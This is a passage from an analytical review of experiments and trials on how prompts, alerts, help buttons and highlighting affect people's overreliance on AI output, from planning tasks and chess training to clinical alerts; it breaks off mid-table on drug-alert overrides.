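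The what-if group had the highest overreliance of the four groups, so comparing it with the assumptions group may overstate how much the assumptions question helped. The reported effect size implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points between the two groups, if participants accepted between half and four fifths of the planted errors. These tests also treat each person's answers on different tasks as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

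The assumptions question also led more people to change their readiness rating than either the what-if question or no question. This measure counts changes in either direction, so it includes people who became more satisfied with a faulty draft. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and for repeated answers from the same person.

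The control group was more alert than ordinary users. They also had to rate the draft twice and write feedback, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. A question about assumptions might make more difference to someone who would otherwise send the draft without checking it.

Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to conditions in rotation, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group, a difference they attribute to dropouts. If the least patient participants dropped out of the assumptions group, those who remained would look more careful even if the question had no effect. Impatience may not explain the difference, though, since 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both questions.

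### A regression that contradicts the averages

A regression in the same paper seems to show the opposite result. It estimates the odds that a participant's feedback was accurate, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. The assumptions question had an odds ratio of 0.45 compared with the control (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75), which means lower odds of accurate feedback. The model estimates the control group's accuracy at 52%, or odds of 1.08. Multiplying by 0.45 gives odds of 0.49, or an accuracy of 33%.

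The last column below shows what the model's figures would mean if it had predicted mistakes instead of accurate answers.

| Condition | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Accuracy in the regression | Accuracy if the model predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| Neither | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The regression puts the four groups in exactly the reverse order. Adjusting for participants' characteristics could change the order somewhat, but is unlikely to reverse it when the groups were broadly similar at the start. The regression also gives higher odds of accurate feedback on the tasks with planted errors, although participants actually gave less accurate feedback on those tasks. Everyone did the same five tasks, so differences between participants can't explain this second reversal.

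The most likely explanation is that the outcome was coded backwards, so that the model predicted mistakes. In their appendix, Ghosh and colleagues interpret the 33% as a lower likelihood of being wrong and describe it as consistent with the unadjusted results. If they did code it backwards, the odds ratio for correct answers is 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, and the assumptions question beat the control after all.

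That remains an inference. The appendix formally defines the outcome as correct identification, and the main text reports that the assumptions question lowered the odds of accurate feedback. The results for personal characteristics are also inconclusive. In the printed model, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking were less accurate, while people with a higher need for cognition were slightly more accurate. Reversing both results would make the first more plausible but the second less so.

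The appendix also gives a p-value of 0.33, corrected for multiple comparisons, for the difference between the assumptions question and the control, but the confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.01.

Citing the abstract as evidence that questions reduce overreliance therefore means relying on an unresolved comparison. The unadjusted averages are better with the assumptions question than with no question, but not significantly. The regression shows a large difference, but whether it is a benefit or a harm depends on how the outcome was coded. Rerunning the regression after checking that coding would probably settle it. For now, the best-supported finding is that the assumptions question did better than the what-if question, because that comparison doesn't depend on the regression.

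### Two questions that differ in more than their subject

Ghosh and colleagues took the two questions from psychologist Diane Halpern's framework of critical thinking. The assumptions question is meant to prompt people to analyse an argument, and the what-if question to test a hypothesis. The researchers suggest that the assumptions question suits plans better because users can find the assumptions in a plan's steps, whereas the what-if question requires them to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences.

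But the questions also differed in how much help they gave. GPT-4o wrote answer options for each step of the assumptions question, while the what-if question used the same template every time and left a blank box for the answer. In the app-review task, the first option for step five nearly reveals the error by stating that the team's confidence matters most. Participants with the what-if question had to find the faulty step unaided. The cost-benefit account of checking would predict the same result, because the options made the error easier to find. The comparison would be fairer if the what-if question had equally specific options.

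Neither question could point directly to the error in the council-minutes plan, because the error was a missing step and the questions asked only about steps the plan included. The published overreliance rates combine all three planted errors, so they don't show whether the assumptions question helped as much with the missing step as with the misguided one.

The minutes also show a difficulty in scoring long texts. The transcript doesn't support the AI draft's claims that Councilmember Richardson introduced the motion and that it passed unanimously. Since the researchers scored feedback against the planted errors, a participant who noticed these claims but not the missing actions would apparently have counted as overreliant.

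Interviews with another 12 people suggest how the questions worked. Five had started with the draft and paid less attention to the plan. The questions sent participants back to the plan, and often to the source material. One person had skimmed the app-review draft and didn't know how to begin checking it, but then returned to a step and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. But the interviewees did the same two main tasks up to three times, once for each condition, so they may have noticed some things in later rounds only because they had seen the drafts before.

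### Critiques beside the AI's suggestions

A gentler design shows users a critique and lets them ignore it. Drosos and colleagues call these critiques "provocations", which are AI-written texts of at most two sentences that point out a weakness in a suggestion or propose an alternative.

In their study, 24 experienced spreadsheet users drew up shortlists with an AI system. Half chose charities for grants, with priority for children, and half chose bad films for a family film night. The system suggested criteria for ranking the options, which participants could apply, edit or delete. For half of the people on each task, every suggested criterion came with a provocation in a yellow box. For example, one criterion favoured charities whose proposals were more specific, and its provocation warned that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

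The critiques appeared without a request, but participants could continue without responding to them. They were on the screen from the start, next to the suggestions they criticised, so they interrupted less than a box that opens midway through a task. Drosos and colleagues found that earlier research did not agree on when such prompts should appear. One investment tool intervened only before important decisions, while a language-learning tool interrupted people at random.

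The researchers told participants that the task had no correct answer, so they couldn't count errors caught. Instead, they measured how similar people's shortlists were, because they worried that AI assistance makes everyone's work alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, median similarity for the charities was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them. For the films, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each median comes from pairwise comparisons among only six people.

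More varied shortlists aren't necessarily better. Shortlists would also become more varied if provocations led some people to drop a sensible criterion. The researchers didn't plant any errors in the grant task, such as a charity that met none of the stated requirements.

The provocations also had no significant effect on how often people reflected aloud, what they did in the interface, how much they trusted the system, or their questionnaire scores for reflective thinking. The positive findings come from what people said while working and in interviews afterwards. Drosos and colleagues conclude from these comments that provocations can make people think critically and monitor their own thinking. How useful people found a provocation depended on the urgency and importance of the task, their expertise, whether they could act on the critique, and whether they felt responsible for the result.

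These comments show that some people used the critiques, but the researchers had also asked everyone to inspect the suggestions and think aloud. Without those instructions, office workers with twenty suggestions to review might soon stop reading the yellow boxes. Drosos and colleagues acknowledge that their interest in critical thinking could bias them towards the provocations, and they discarded many initial themes after looking for other interpretations.

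*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes two systems whose prompts use knowledge of a particular field. ArtBot is a conversational companion for interpreting fine art, and Privy helps people identify privacy risks in AI products and think of ways to reduce them. ArtBot's study had 13 participants, and Privy's had about as many. The paper covers the systems' designs and how users responded to them; performance comparisons are in earlier papers. It therefore can't show whether such prompts would help people catch more of an AI system's mistakes.

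### Reflective questions about meals

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) could measure accuracy because its questions had correct answers. Its 108 participants made 20 choices about meals for managing diabetes. They made each choice alone, again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six kinds of extra support. One kind was AI-generated questions meant to prompt reflection on the suggestion. The others were text explanations, visual explanations, confidence levels, a request to estimate their own confidence and the AI's, and a chart comparing their past performance with the AI's.

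The AI was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 decisions. Participants had chosen correctly on their own in 203 of those cases, but in 94 of the 203 they abandoned the right answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the extra support appeared, 358 of the 486 answers were wrong, so there were many mistakes the questions could help participants correct.

Participants who received the questions did not become significantly more accurate (p = 0.302), and the rise in their measured engagement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Confidence levels significantly improved both. The results are weak evidence that questions don't work, because only 18 people received them and each person saw, on average, only four or five wrong suggestions. The questions also came after participants had already answered twice, and the veterinary study by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that people seldom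 revise a diagnosis they have already recorded.

Chen and colleagues also looked at whether people became better at separating good advice from bad, but their conclusions conflict. In one passage, they report that the questions significantly improved people's ability to follow correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. In another, they write that the questions reduced this ability but made decisions more accurate. In the abstract, they suggest that the questions may have lowered performance.

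Their results for trust are also unclear. The text reports a significant fall in trust after people received the questions (p = 0.032), but the results table gives that figure for the performance chart. The table's figures for the questions show a smaller fall, from 5.67 to 5.28, which could be due to chance. Until the authors correct these discrepancies, the study can't support claims that reflective questions reduce overreliance or damage trust.

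People did find the questions less convenient. Their average rating for ease and usefulness was 3.9, compared with 5.4 for text explanations.

### Feeling informed and being informed

People who learn with an AI system can misjudge how much they have learned. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three versions of a system called Deep3 in a study of students. Interviews with 16 students shaped Deep3's design. One wanted something like "asking a question to yourself but to a more professional you", and another said that seeing an answer they knew was wrong would make them stop and think.

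The three versions offered explanations from a "future self", contrasts between correct and incorrect ideas, and guided hints. The researchers assigned each of 85 participants at European universities to one of the four designs, or about 21 people per design. Participants used their assigned design to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle.

People who used the standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Guided hints produced the largest gains in learning without a matching rise in frustration. The future-self explanations took more mental effort, but people who used them judged their own understanding most accurately.

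The experiment measured understanding and learning, not whether people could catch a wrong answer. It is still relevant to on-demand checking, because a student who wrongly believes she understands a concept has little reason to ask for a check. However, Deep3 changed much more than whether the system asked a question. Guided hints also withhold the full answer, and a student who has to complete the answer herself may learn more for that reason alone.

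The studies differ in whether they measured errors caught, answers changed or only people's impressions.

| Study | Errors caught | Answers changed | What people felt or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people | Yes, three planted errors | Yes, readiness ratings | Helpfulness, effort and critical thinking |
| Drosos and colleagues, 24 people | No | Edits to the AI's criteria, and differences between shortlists | Reflection, trust and comments |
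| *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, two small studies | No | No | Observed responses to the prompts |
| Chen and colleagues, 108 people | Yes, through decision accuracy | Yes, across three answers | Trust, satisfaction and ease of use |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues, 85 people | No, but they measured learning | No | Perceived understanding and workload |

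Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in how helpful users rated the what-if question and the assumptions question. Their abstract nevertheless says that users found the what-if question more helpful although it was less effective, which would be a clear gap between perceived helpfulness and performance. People who answered both questions rated them as significantly more helpful than did people who answered only one. In the interviews, six of the 12 participants preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

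The group that answered both questions gave the highest helpfulness ratings, but its overreliance was not significantly lower than any other group's. Perhaps people take extra work as a sign that they are thinking more carefully. The group that answered no question gave the lowest ratings for critical thinking, but the four groups' ratings did not differ by more than chance could explain.

A company that tested both designs by asking employees which felt more useful would probably choose to ask both questions. But in the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the designs that reduced overreliance as more complex. Ratings can therefore mislead in either direction, and neither enjoyment nor annoyance shows whether people are catching errors. The 2025 survey of knowledge workers has the same weakness because it asked people to report their own critical thinking.

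### Can an AI's question steer the user?

An AI system's questions direct the user's attention. If the system has misunderstood the task, it may ask about an unimportant part of its answer or include a false claim in the question. The user may then feel that she has examined the work carefully when she has looked only at what the system asked about. Drosos and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot helped researchers write more critically about the risks of their work but could also give them a false sense of having been thorough.

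In the materials from the 214-person experiment, for example, one of GPT-4o's answer options for the app-review plan included the claim that "the 300-word limit" forces the writer to focus. The task required a short report but had no word limit, and the AI's draft was 521 words. A participant who believed the option could have criticised the draft for its length and thought no further about the missing complaints.

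False information in a prompt can also alert people to a problem. One participant in the diabetes study noticed that the AI kept referring to pizza when there was none on the plate, and called the system unreliable. Another said the mistake made them want to choose the other meal. However, an AI can misidentify a food and still recommend the better of two meals.

AI text may influence people even when they don't copy it. Drosos and colleagues cite evidence that writing with an opinionated language model changes the writer's own opinions. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to complete two writing tasks about a short story, with an AI suggestion for at least one. When people saw a complete AI answer before writing, their responses resembled it more in wording and sentiment. The researchers then built an interface that shows writers how closely their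 text matches the AI's. In a trial with four people, it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing, but that doesn't show that they would reject a misleading question.

One reply to the objection is that a question, unlike an answer, leaves the conclusion to the user. Designers can also limit the system's influence. Drosos and colleagues wrote their provocations as plain warnings instead of giving the system a personality, and participants could ignore them. Ghosh and colleagues let participants write their own assumption instead of choosing one of GPT-4o's. The only AI-written claims in their what-if question were the steps of the plan it asked about. That question did worse than the assumptions question, so removing the AI's influence may also remove useful guidance.

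The effect of steering depends on how often the system's questions point to errors. Suppose the analyst's summary has twelve sentences, one of which contains an error, and she has time to check three. If she picks all three at random, she has a 25% chance of checking the one with the error. Now suppose she first checks the sentence a question points to, then picks the other two at random. If the question points to the error 20% of the time, her chance of checking it rises to about 35%. If it does so only 2% of the time, because the AI is confident in its mistake, her chance falls to about 20%.

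The break-even point in this example is one in twelve, the same as choosing at random. As with a detector's flags, it is higher if her own doubts are better than chance. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people a question about the faulty sentence, a question about a sound one, or no question. If people asked about the sound sentence overrelied more than those asked nothing, that would show that a badly aimed question does harm. Neither Drosos and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues varied the aim of their prompts.

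Questions based on the user's original request could avoid some of the problem. In the council-minutes task, GPT-4o wrote assumptions for six steps, none of which dealt with follow-up actions. A fixed question such as "What did the task ask for that this plan leaves out?" would direct people to the instructions, where they could find the missing item without relying on the AI to detect it.

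## Randomised trials in clinics, chess clubs and workplaces

People in a laboratory experiment usually look at the AI's output because the researchers have asked them to judge it. At work, people are busy with other things and may not notice a warning. Randomised trials in real settings can show how much this difference matters. But few of these trials include planted errors, so most don't measure whether people catch an AI system's mistakes.

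### A suicide-risk warning as a pop-up or an icon

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared an interruptive design with a quieter one in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US. These clinics don't ask every patient about suicide, although some conditions they treat, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk. When a patient checked in, a statistical model estimated their risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days from their diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details. If the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly selected which of the two designs to use to inform the clinician.

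In about half of these visits, a window opened with the warning, and the clinician could choose to assess the patient's risk in person or dismiss the window. In the other half, an icon with the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the panel where the software summarises each patient's details. If the clinician moved the pointer over the icon, the same window opened. Both designs let clinicians carry on without responding. The icon design was only partly on demand, because clinicians had to notice the icon and open the window themselves, but the icon appeared without a request.

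The trial lasted six months and covered 596 of the clinics' 7,732 visits. The software randomly assigned one of the two designs at each visit, so any of the 71 clinicians could encounter both.

| | Pop-up | Quiet icon |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Documented share of the decisions to assess | 52% | 92% |

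Walsh and colleagues had predicted rates of 20% and 5%, so the pop-up did about twice as well as they expected. The rate of deciding to screen was about 11 times as high with the pop-up. They report "18-fold higher rates", but 18 is the odds ratio.

Only about half of the decisions made through the pop-up led to a documented assessment. In the other 58 visits, the clinician may have asked about suicide without writing it down, or may have chosen an option just to close the window. Clinicians who used the icon nearly always documented an assessment, probably because only those already interested in the warning opened it. Even so, the pop-up produced almost six times as many documented assessments as the icon.

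A year earlier, when the same clinics had neither design, clinicians documented assessments in 64 of 832 visits (8%) by patients with similar predicted risk. Walsh and colleagues conclude that the pop-up nearly tripled the rate. That comparison isn't randomised, and the two counts may not be comparable. The earlier figure comes from a search of all the notes, whereas all the documented assessments in the trial appear to come from visits where the clinician had first chosen to assess the patient through the alert. The trial's count would then omit assessments by clinicians who asked about suicide without using the icon, which might explain why the icon group did worse than clinicians who had received no warning.

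### Acting on a warning and judging it

The pop-up led clinicians to assess more patients, but that doesn't show that they judged the model's warnings better. Clinicians in effect accepted a warning by choosing to assess the patient and rejected it by dismissing the window, so measuring their scrutiny would require knowing which warnings were right. The trial couldn't establish that, because no patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the 30 days after the visit.

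The model's risk estimates averaged a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may be missing from Vanderbilt's records because other hospitals treated them, but the model may also have overestimated the risk. If it did, some clinicians had good reason to dismiss the pop-up, yet the trial's main measure treats their dismissals as failures of the design. Clinicians left comments on only 40 visits, and in four of these they objected that the alert didn't suit the patient. There is little evidence of how the rest weighed the warning.

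More responses to warnings can help patients even if clinicians judge the warnings no better. If the patient needed help in 10 of the 289 pop-up visits, clinicians who chose 42% of the visits at random would carry out an assessment in about four of those ten, compared with fewer than one at the icon's rate of 4%. This is a strong argument for the pop-up when a needless assessment takes a few minutes and a missed one could lead to a death. It would be a weaker argument for a pop-up that recommended a drug, because accepting a wrong recommendation could harm the patient.

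The trial also provides little evidence about habituation. The 71 clinicians saw an average of about four pop-ups each in six months, far fewer than the other alerts that clinicians see and dismiss in routine care.

### Two alerts for the same heart drug

Clinicians might ignore an alert that doesn't interrupt them because they disagree with it or because they never see it. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019), a small usability study, suggests that not seeing it is a common reason. The researchers built two versions of an alert for hospital patients with heart failure who weren't taking an ACE inhibitor, a drug that often helps them. One version opened a box when the clinician began ordering laboratory tests. The other was a link in a sidebar checklist that opened the same box when clicked.

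Twelve clinicians tried both versions in random order, thinking aloud as they worked. Seven didn't quickly notice the link, and the researchers had to point it out. Four of the seven had used the pop-up first, so even people who had just read the alert could miss it in the sidebar.

The clinicians all noticed the pop-up, but they might not read it at work. One said of such alerts, "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss." The box gave the patient's blood pressure, kidney function and potassium level, along with the usual reasons for not prescribing the drug. Clinicians need this information to decide whether the recommendation is safe, so they can't judge it if they close the box unread.

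Clinicians' preferences depended partly on their jobs. A second-year resident who went through every patient's checklist at the end of the day liked the link, while a first-year resident thought the pop-up would help with things that get missed in urgent situations. Some clinicians on surgical services considered the drug outside their responsibility and wanted to dismiss the alert for themselves but leave it for colleagues.

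One participant suggested combining the designs by keeping a link always available and opening a pop-up only if nobody has reviewed the checklist by the end of the day. This seems promising, but a study of 12 people can identify problems with the designs without showing how common they are, and none of the participants had to spot a wrong recommendation.

### Chess tips with and without a help button

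*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, 2025) reports a trial in chess clubs that gave all players automatic alerts and gave half of them a help button as well. The trial had 216 players, according to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026). They had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. Each received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

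For 12 weeks, alongside their usual coaching, they played against a chess program set to their own level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's page about the platform, shows that when a position contained an important opportunity, the software told the player that there was an optimal move, but not what it was. After the player moved, the software either confirmed that they had found it or showed the move they had missed and explained why it mattered.

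Players with the button got the same alerts and feedback. They could also click at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

When the researchers later tested players without help, those who had trained with only the automatic alerts had improved by 64%, and those who had also had the button by 30%. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, a difference remained in tests several weeks later. Players with the button had done better during the training games, so judging the two versions by those games would have favoured the one players learned less from.

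Players with the button also used it more as the weeks passed. Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that requests rose from about 5 a game in the first week to 11 in the twelfth. Players knew the risk, and one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." According to Glessmer's account, when players with the button were asked what they would choose for future training, the most popular answer, given by 40%, was no tips at all.

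Poulidis and his colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gains. One is that the button replaced productive struggle, or work on positions that are hard for a player but within reach. Requests for help on these positions accounted for the shortfall, while requests on very easy or very hard positions had little effect. The other is that players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it reduced their sense of accomplishment.

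Less practice probably doesn't fully explain the difference. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%, still well above 30%. The random assignment shows that adding the button reduced learning, but because players chose when to click and how much to play, it is weaker evidence of how the button did so.

Motivated players, measured by the hours a week they had spent on chess before the trial, lost less from having the button, but more skilled players did not. Workplaces may therefore be wrong to expect their experts to manage on-demand help sensibly, though a chess club and an office differ in many ways.

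### What attention signals can and can't show

Poulidis calls the automatic alerts "attention signals", which flag an important decision without recommending an answer. He suggests that they encourage people to think without making them dependent on help. An equivalent for the policy analyst would be a note reading "this figure matters" beside one sentence of the summary, leaving her to find the figure in the report.

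The trial can't show how well attention signals work, because both groups received them. Glessmer mentions that both groups learned more than club players who weren't in the study. But that difference could come from anything on the platform, including the extra games, quizzes and payments, and people who join a training programme may differ from those who don't.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to decide when to alert the player, because a strong chess program can calculate when one move is much better than the others. Software that checks an AI summary usually has to guess which sentence needs checking.

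The button let players ask for help, but it also gave them complete solutions, which the automatic alerts never did before a move. Isolating the effect of asking would have required a group that received the same solutions automatically, or one that had to request the same vague alerts. Players who saw the best move every three or four moves without asking might have learned just as little.

In a related trial, described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, students worked on programming problems with an AI chatbot available. One group got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other, software used students' conversations with the chatbot and their attempted solutions to decide when to move them on to harder problems. The second group did better, so a system can benefit learners by making a decision for them without limiting their access to help.

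The trial didn't measure scrutiny. The researchers use "over-reliance" to mean asking for help so often that it hinders learning. A strong chess program's best move is very rarely wrong, so a player who followed every tip would win more training games and have almost no errors to catch. The result could still matter for scrutiny later, because someone who has learned less chess is probably less able to recognise bad advice, but the trial didn't test that.

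### Early and delayed access to an AI tutor

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the chess researchers suggest that designers make people wait before they get help, for instance for 30 seconds, but they hadn't tested a delay. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested a longer delay, with a different kind of help, and it didn't improve learning.

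In one trial, 334 students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook for a test. One group had an AI tutor beside the text throughout, a second got the tutor only after reading alone for 10 minutes, and a third had only the text. The tutor was a chatbot based on GPT-4 that drew on the course material, and students could ask it anything. The students then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor, earning €0.25 for each correct answer.

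The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that students who read first would do better. They did worse.

| | Tutor throughout | Tutor after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Test score compared with text only, in standard deviations | +0.34 | +0.13 (could be chance) |
| Average time before the first question to the tutor | 5.7 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Average number of questions to the tutor | 6.1 | 7.0 |
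| Change in confidence about the test, in standard deviations | +0.20 | +0.22 |

The abstract says that unrestricted access was significantly better than delayed access, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 5% in test score. The p-value was 0.066, which the paper calls only marginally significant. These figures are consistent with anything from no real difference to an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations for unrestricted access. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the delay did harm, but fairly good evidence that it brought no substantial benefit.

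Students with constant access read on their own for nearly six minutes on average before asking the tutor anything, then gradually asked more questions. Those with delayed access sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat window opened. Fischer and colleagues think that confusion had built up while these students couldn't ask questions, and that the burst disrupted their learning. That may be so, but these students also had 10 minutes less with a useful tutor, which could explain the result on its own.

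Students in all the groups thought it best to read for at least 15 of the 25 minutes before turning to a tutor. Those with constant access asked much sooner, just as the chess players clicked more often than they thought wise. This reduced how much the chess players learned, but it probably did the students no harm. People's own view of how long to wait may therefore be a poor guide for setting a delay.

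Fischer and colleagues didn't record whether the tutor gave wrong answers or whether students noticed. Their most relevant finding is that students with delayed access became about as confident as those with constant access, although the delayed group's scores had improved less. On-demand checking relies on people knowing when they are unsure, so a design that raises confidence faster than knowledge could make them less likely to ask for a check.

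### Highlighted errors in company profiles

Unlike these trials, an experiment at the consulting firm Accenture measured how many errors people caught in AI-generated text. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the study, which researchers from Accenture and MIT ran in the early years of ChatGPT. The participants were all research professionals at Accenture, and *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) puts their number at 140.

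Participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, a familiar kind of work. The researchers gave them text from ChatGPT and the prompts that had produced it. They could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source.

Some participants saw coloured highlighting. Purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public sources, and was therefore likely to be correct. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. A blue list below the text gave points from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. One group saw all three colours ("full friction"), another saw only orange and blue ("medium friction"), and a control group saw plain text. The highlighting appeared automatically, and nobody had to respond to it.

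| | Plain text | Orange and blue | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time on the first summary | – | No significant difference | 43% |
| Extra time on the second summary | – | No significant difference | 61% |

The control group also missed more errors than the groups with highlighting, 31% more in the first task and 10% more in the second. The researchers concluded that the medium version best balanced accuracy and speed.

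Participants who had the blue list dealt with many more omissions, but the hard part was identifying the missing points, and the list already named each one. It is more surprising that they still dealt with only about half of them. Some may have decided that a point didn't belong in the summary, and others may not have read to the end.

The figures for errors are harder to interpret because the article doesn't give the underlying rates. Missing 31% more could mean missing 13 errors instead of 10, or 4 instead of 3. The article also doesn't report how often participants deleted true statements that the tool had marked in orange, so readers can't tell whether highlighting improved participants' judgement or made them more willing to delete whatever was orange.

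The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked. Results for these errors could have shown whether highlighting makes people more careful in general or less careful about anything the tool hasn't flagged, but the article reports marked and unmarked errors together. In all groups, participants' final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to the ChatGPT text they had received, so an unmarked error had a good chance of remaining.

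The researchers also used both algorithms and human judgement to prepare the coloured highlights, and the article calls the tool "hypothetical". An automatic detector would probably miss more errors and flag more true statements. ChatGPT's early mistakes may also have been easier to spot than those of later systems.

Afterwards, participants in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline, the MIT researcher on the project, takes this as a sign of overconfidence. That doesn't seem to follow, because the groups with highlighting caught more errors without claiming to be more aware of them, which looks more like people failing to notice that the tool had helped. To show overconfidence, the researchers would have to compare how many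 errors each person thought they had caught with how many they really caught.

Gosline has since described friction more favourably than these figures justify. UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* quotes her as saying it improved accuracy "without meaningfully increasing task time". If she means this experiment, her claim fits only the two-colour version, and with roughly 47 people per group, "no significant difference" does not rule out a noticeable delay.

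The Accenture highlighting experiment had no on-demand version. Giving some participants a button that turned the colours on would have tested whether professionals ask for a check when they need one. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises a later three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, which varied whether practising patent lawyers had AI rather than how its output appeared. AI improved the lawyers' drafts, but in a later task without it, only the senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group.

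### What counted as success

| Trial | What differed between the groups | What counted as success | Errors for people to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues | Warning in a pop-up or behind an icon | Choosing to assess the patient | Unknown |
| Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani | A button that revealed the best move | Chess skill without help | Very few |
| Fischer and colleagues | Tutor from the start, after 10 minutes or never | Test score without the tutor | Not measured |
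| Accenture and MIT | Three colours, two or none | Errors and omissions found, and time taken | Yes, some of them planted |

The Vanderbilt and chess trials both seem to support systems that offer help unprompted, but they measure almost opposite things. The Vanderbilt trial counted it as a success when clinicians responded to the assistance more often, whereas chess players who used the button more often were learning less. The difference makes sense because the clinic wanted patients assessed that day, while the chess coaches wanted players who could manage alone. A hospital training junior doctors wants both, and a pop-up that names the patients to assess might get those patients assessed while teaching the doctors little about recognising risk themselves.

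Within one trial, the result can reverse depending on whether people have the AI during the test. In a study of high-school mathematics, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), students with a standard ChatGPT interface earned 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in exams without AI, according to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also found that people did worse on their own after having AI help. Effects on speed and accuracy can differ too. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students, those with AI support progressed more slowly and tried fewer questions but answered more accurately.

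That doesn't explain why on-demand help reduced learning in the chess trial but probably not in the tutor trial, since both tested people without AI. The kind of help explains the difference better. The chess button performed the task that players were meant to practise, whereas the tutor explained a text that students still had to remember for a test whose questions they hadn't seen. Fischer and colleagues cite the high-school mathematics trial in support, because the harm there disappeared when the researchers instructed the AI to encourage students to work through problems instead of simply giving answers. In the first of the two physics trials in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, where use was compulsory, low-achieving students also improved with AI-generated hints, while middling students who received ordinary workbook answers did worse.

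The length of a trial may matter too. The chess players' requests rose from 5 to 11 a game over 12 weeks, whereas the economics students had only 25 minutes for their habits to change. If Fischer and colleagues had run weekly sessions for a term, their students might have started asking the tutor questions before reading anything, or learned which questions were worth asking. A longer trial could distinguish these possibilities by recording how soon students turned to the tutor each week and periodically testing them without it.

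## Usage records, deployments and surveys

Records of everyday use can cover months of work, long enough for people to form habits around a warning or a button. But most records show only what people clicked, because nobody has established which outputs were wrong. Hospitals keep such records for drug alerts, and the AI company Anthropic has published similar figures for its coding agent.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

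When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, the hospital's software can interrupt with a warning, which the doctor can override. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 of these alerts for inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020, of which doctors overrode 6,551 (92%). Other hospitals have similar rates. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90%, and warns that clinicians who get used to overriding false alarms can miss real ones.

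These alerts concern the doctor's own prescription, not an AI output, but they show how people respond to a kind of interruption they have seen many times.

Doctors sometimes override an alert and still take its advice. In Medina, the most common reasons they gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did, they followed the advice in about 3,900 of the overridden alerts. They overrode the remaining 2,600 or so, 37% of all alerts, for other reasons. But a busy doctor may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest, so researchers would have to check whether the doctors actually monitored those patients.

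Doctors may also be right to override many alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers examined the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher among the hospital's other alerts.

Suppose 73 of every 1,000 alerts are relevant. One doctor judges every alert correctly and so dismisses 927, while another dismisses 927 at random.

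| | Judges every alert correctly | Dismisses alerts at random |
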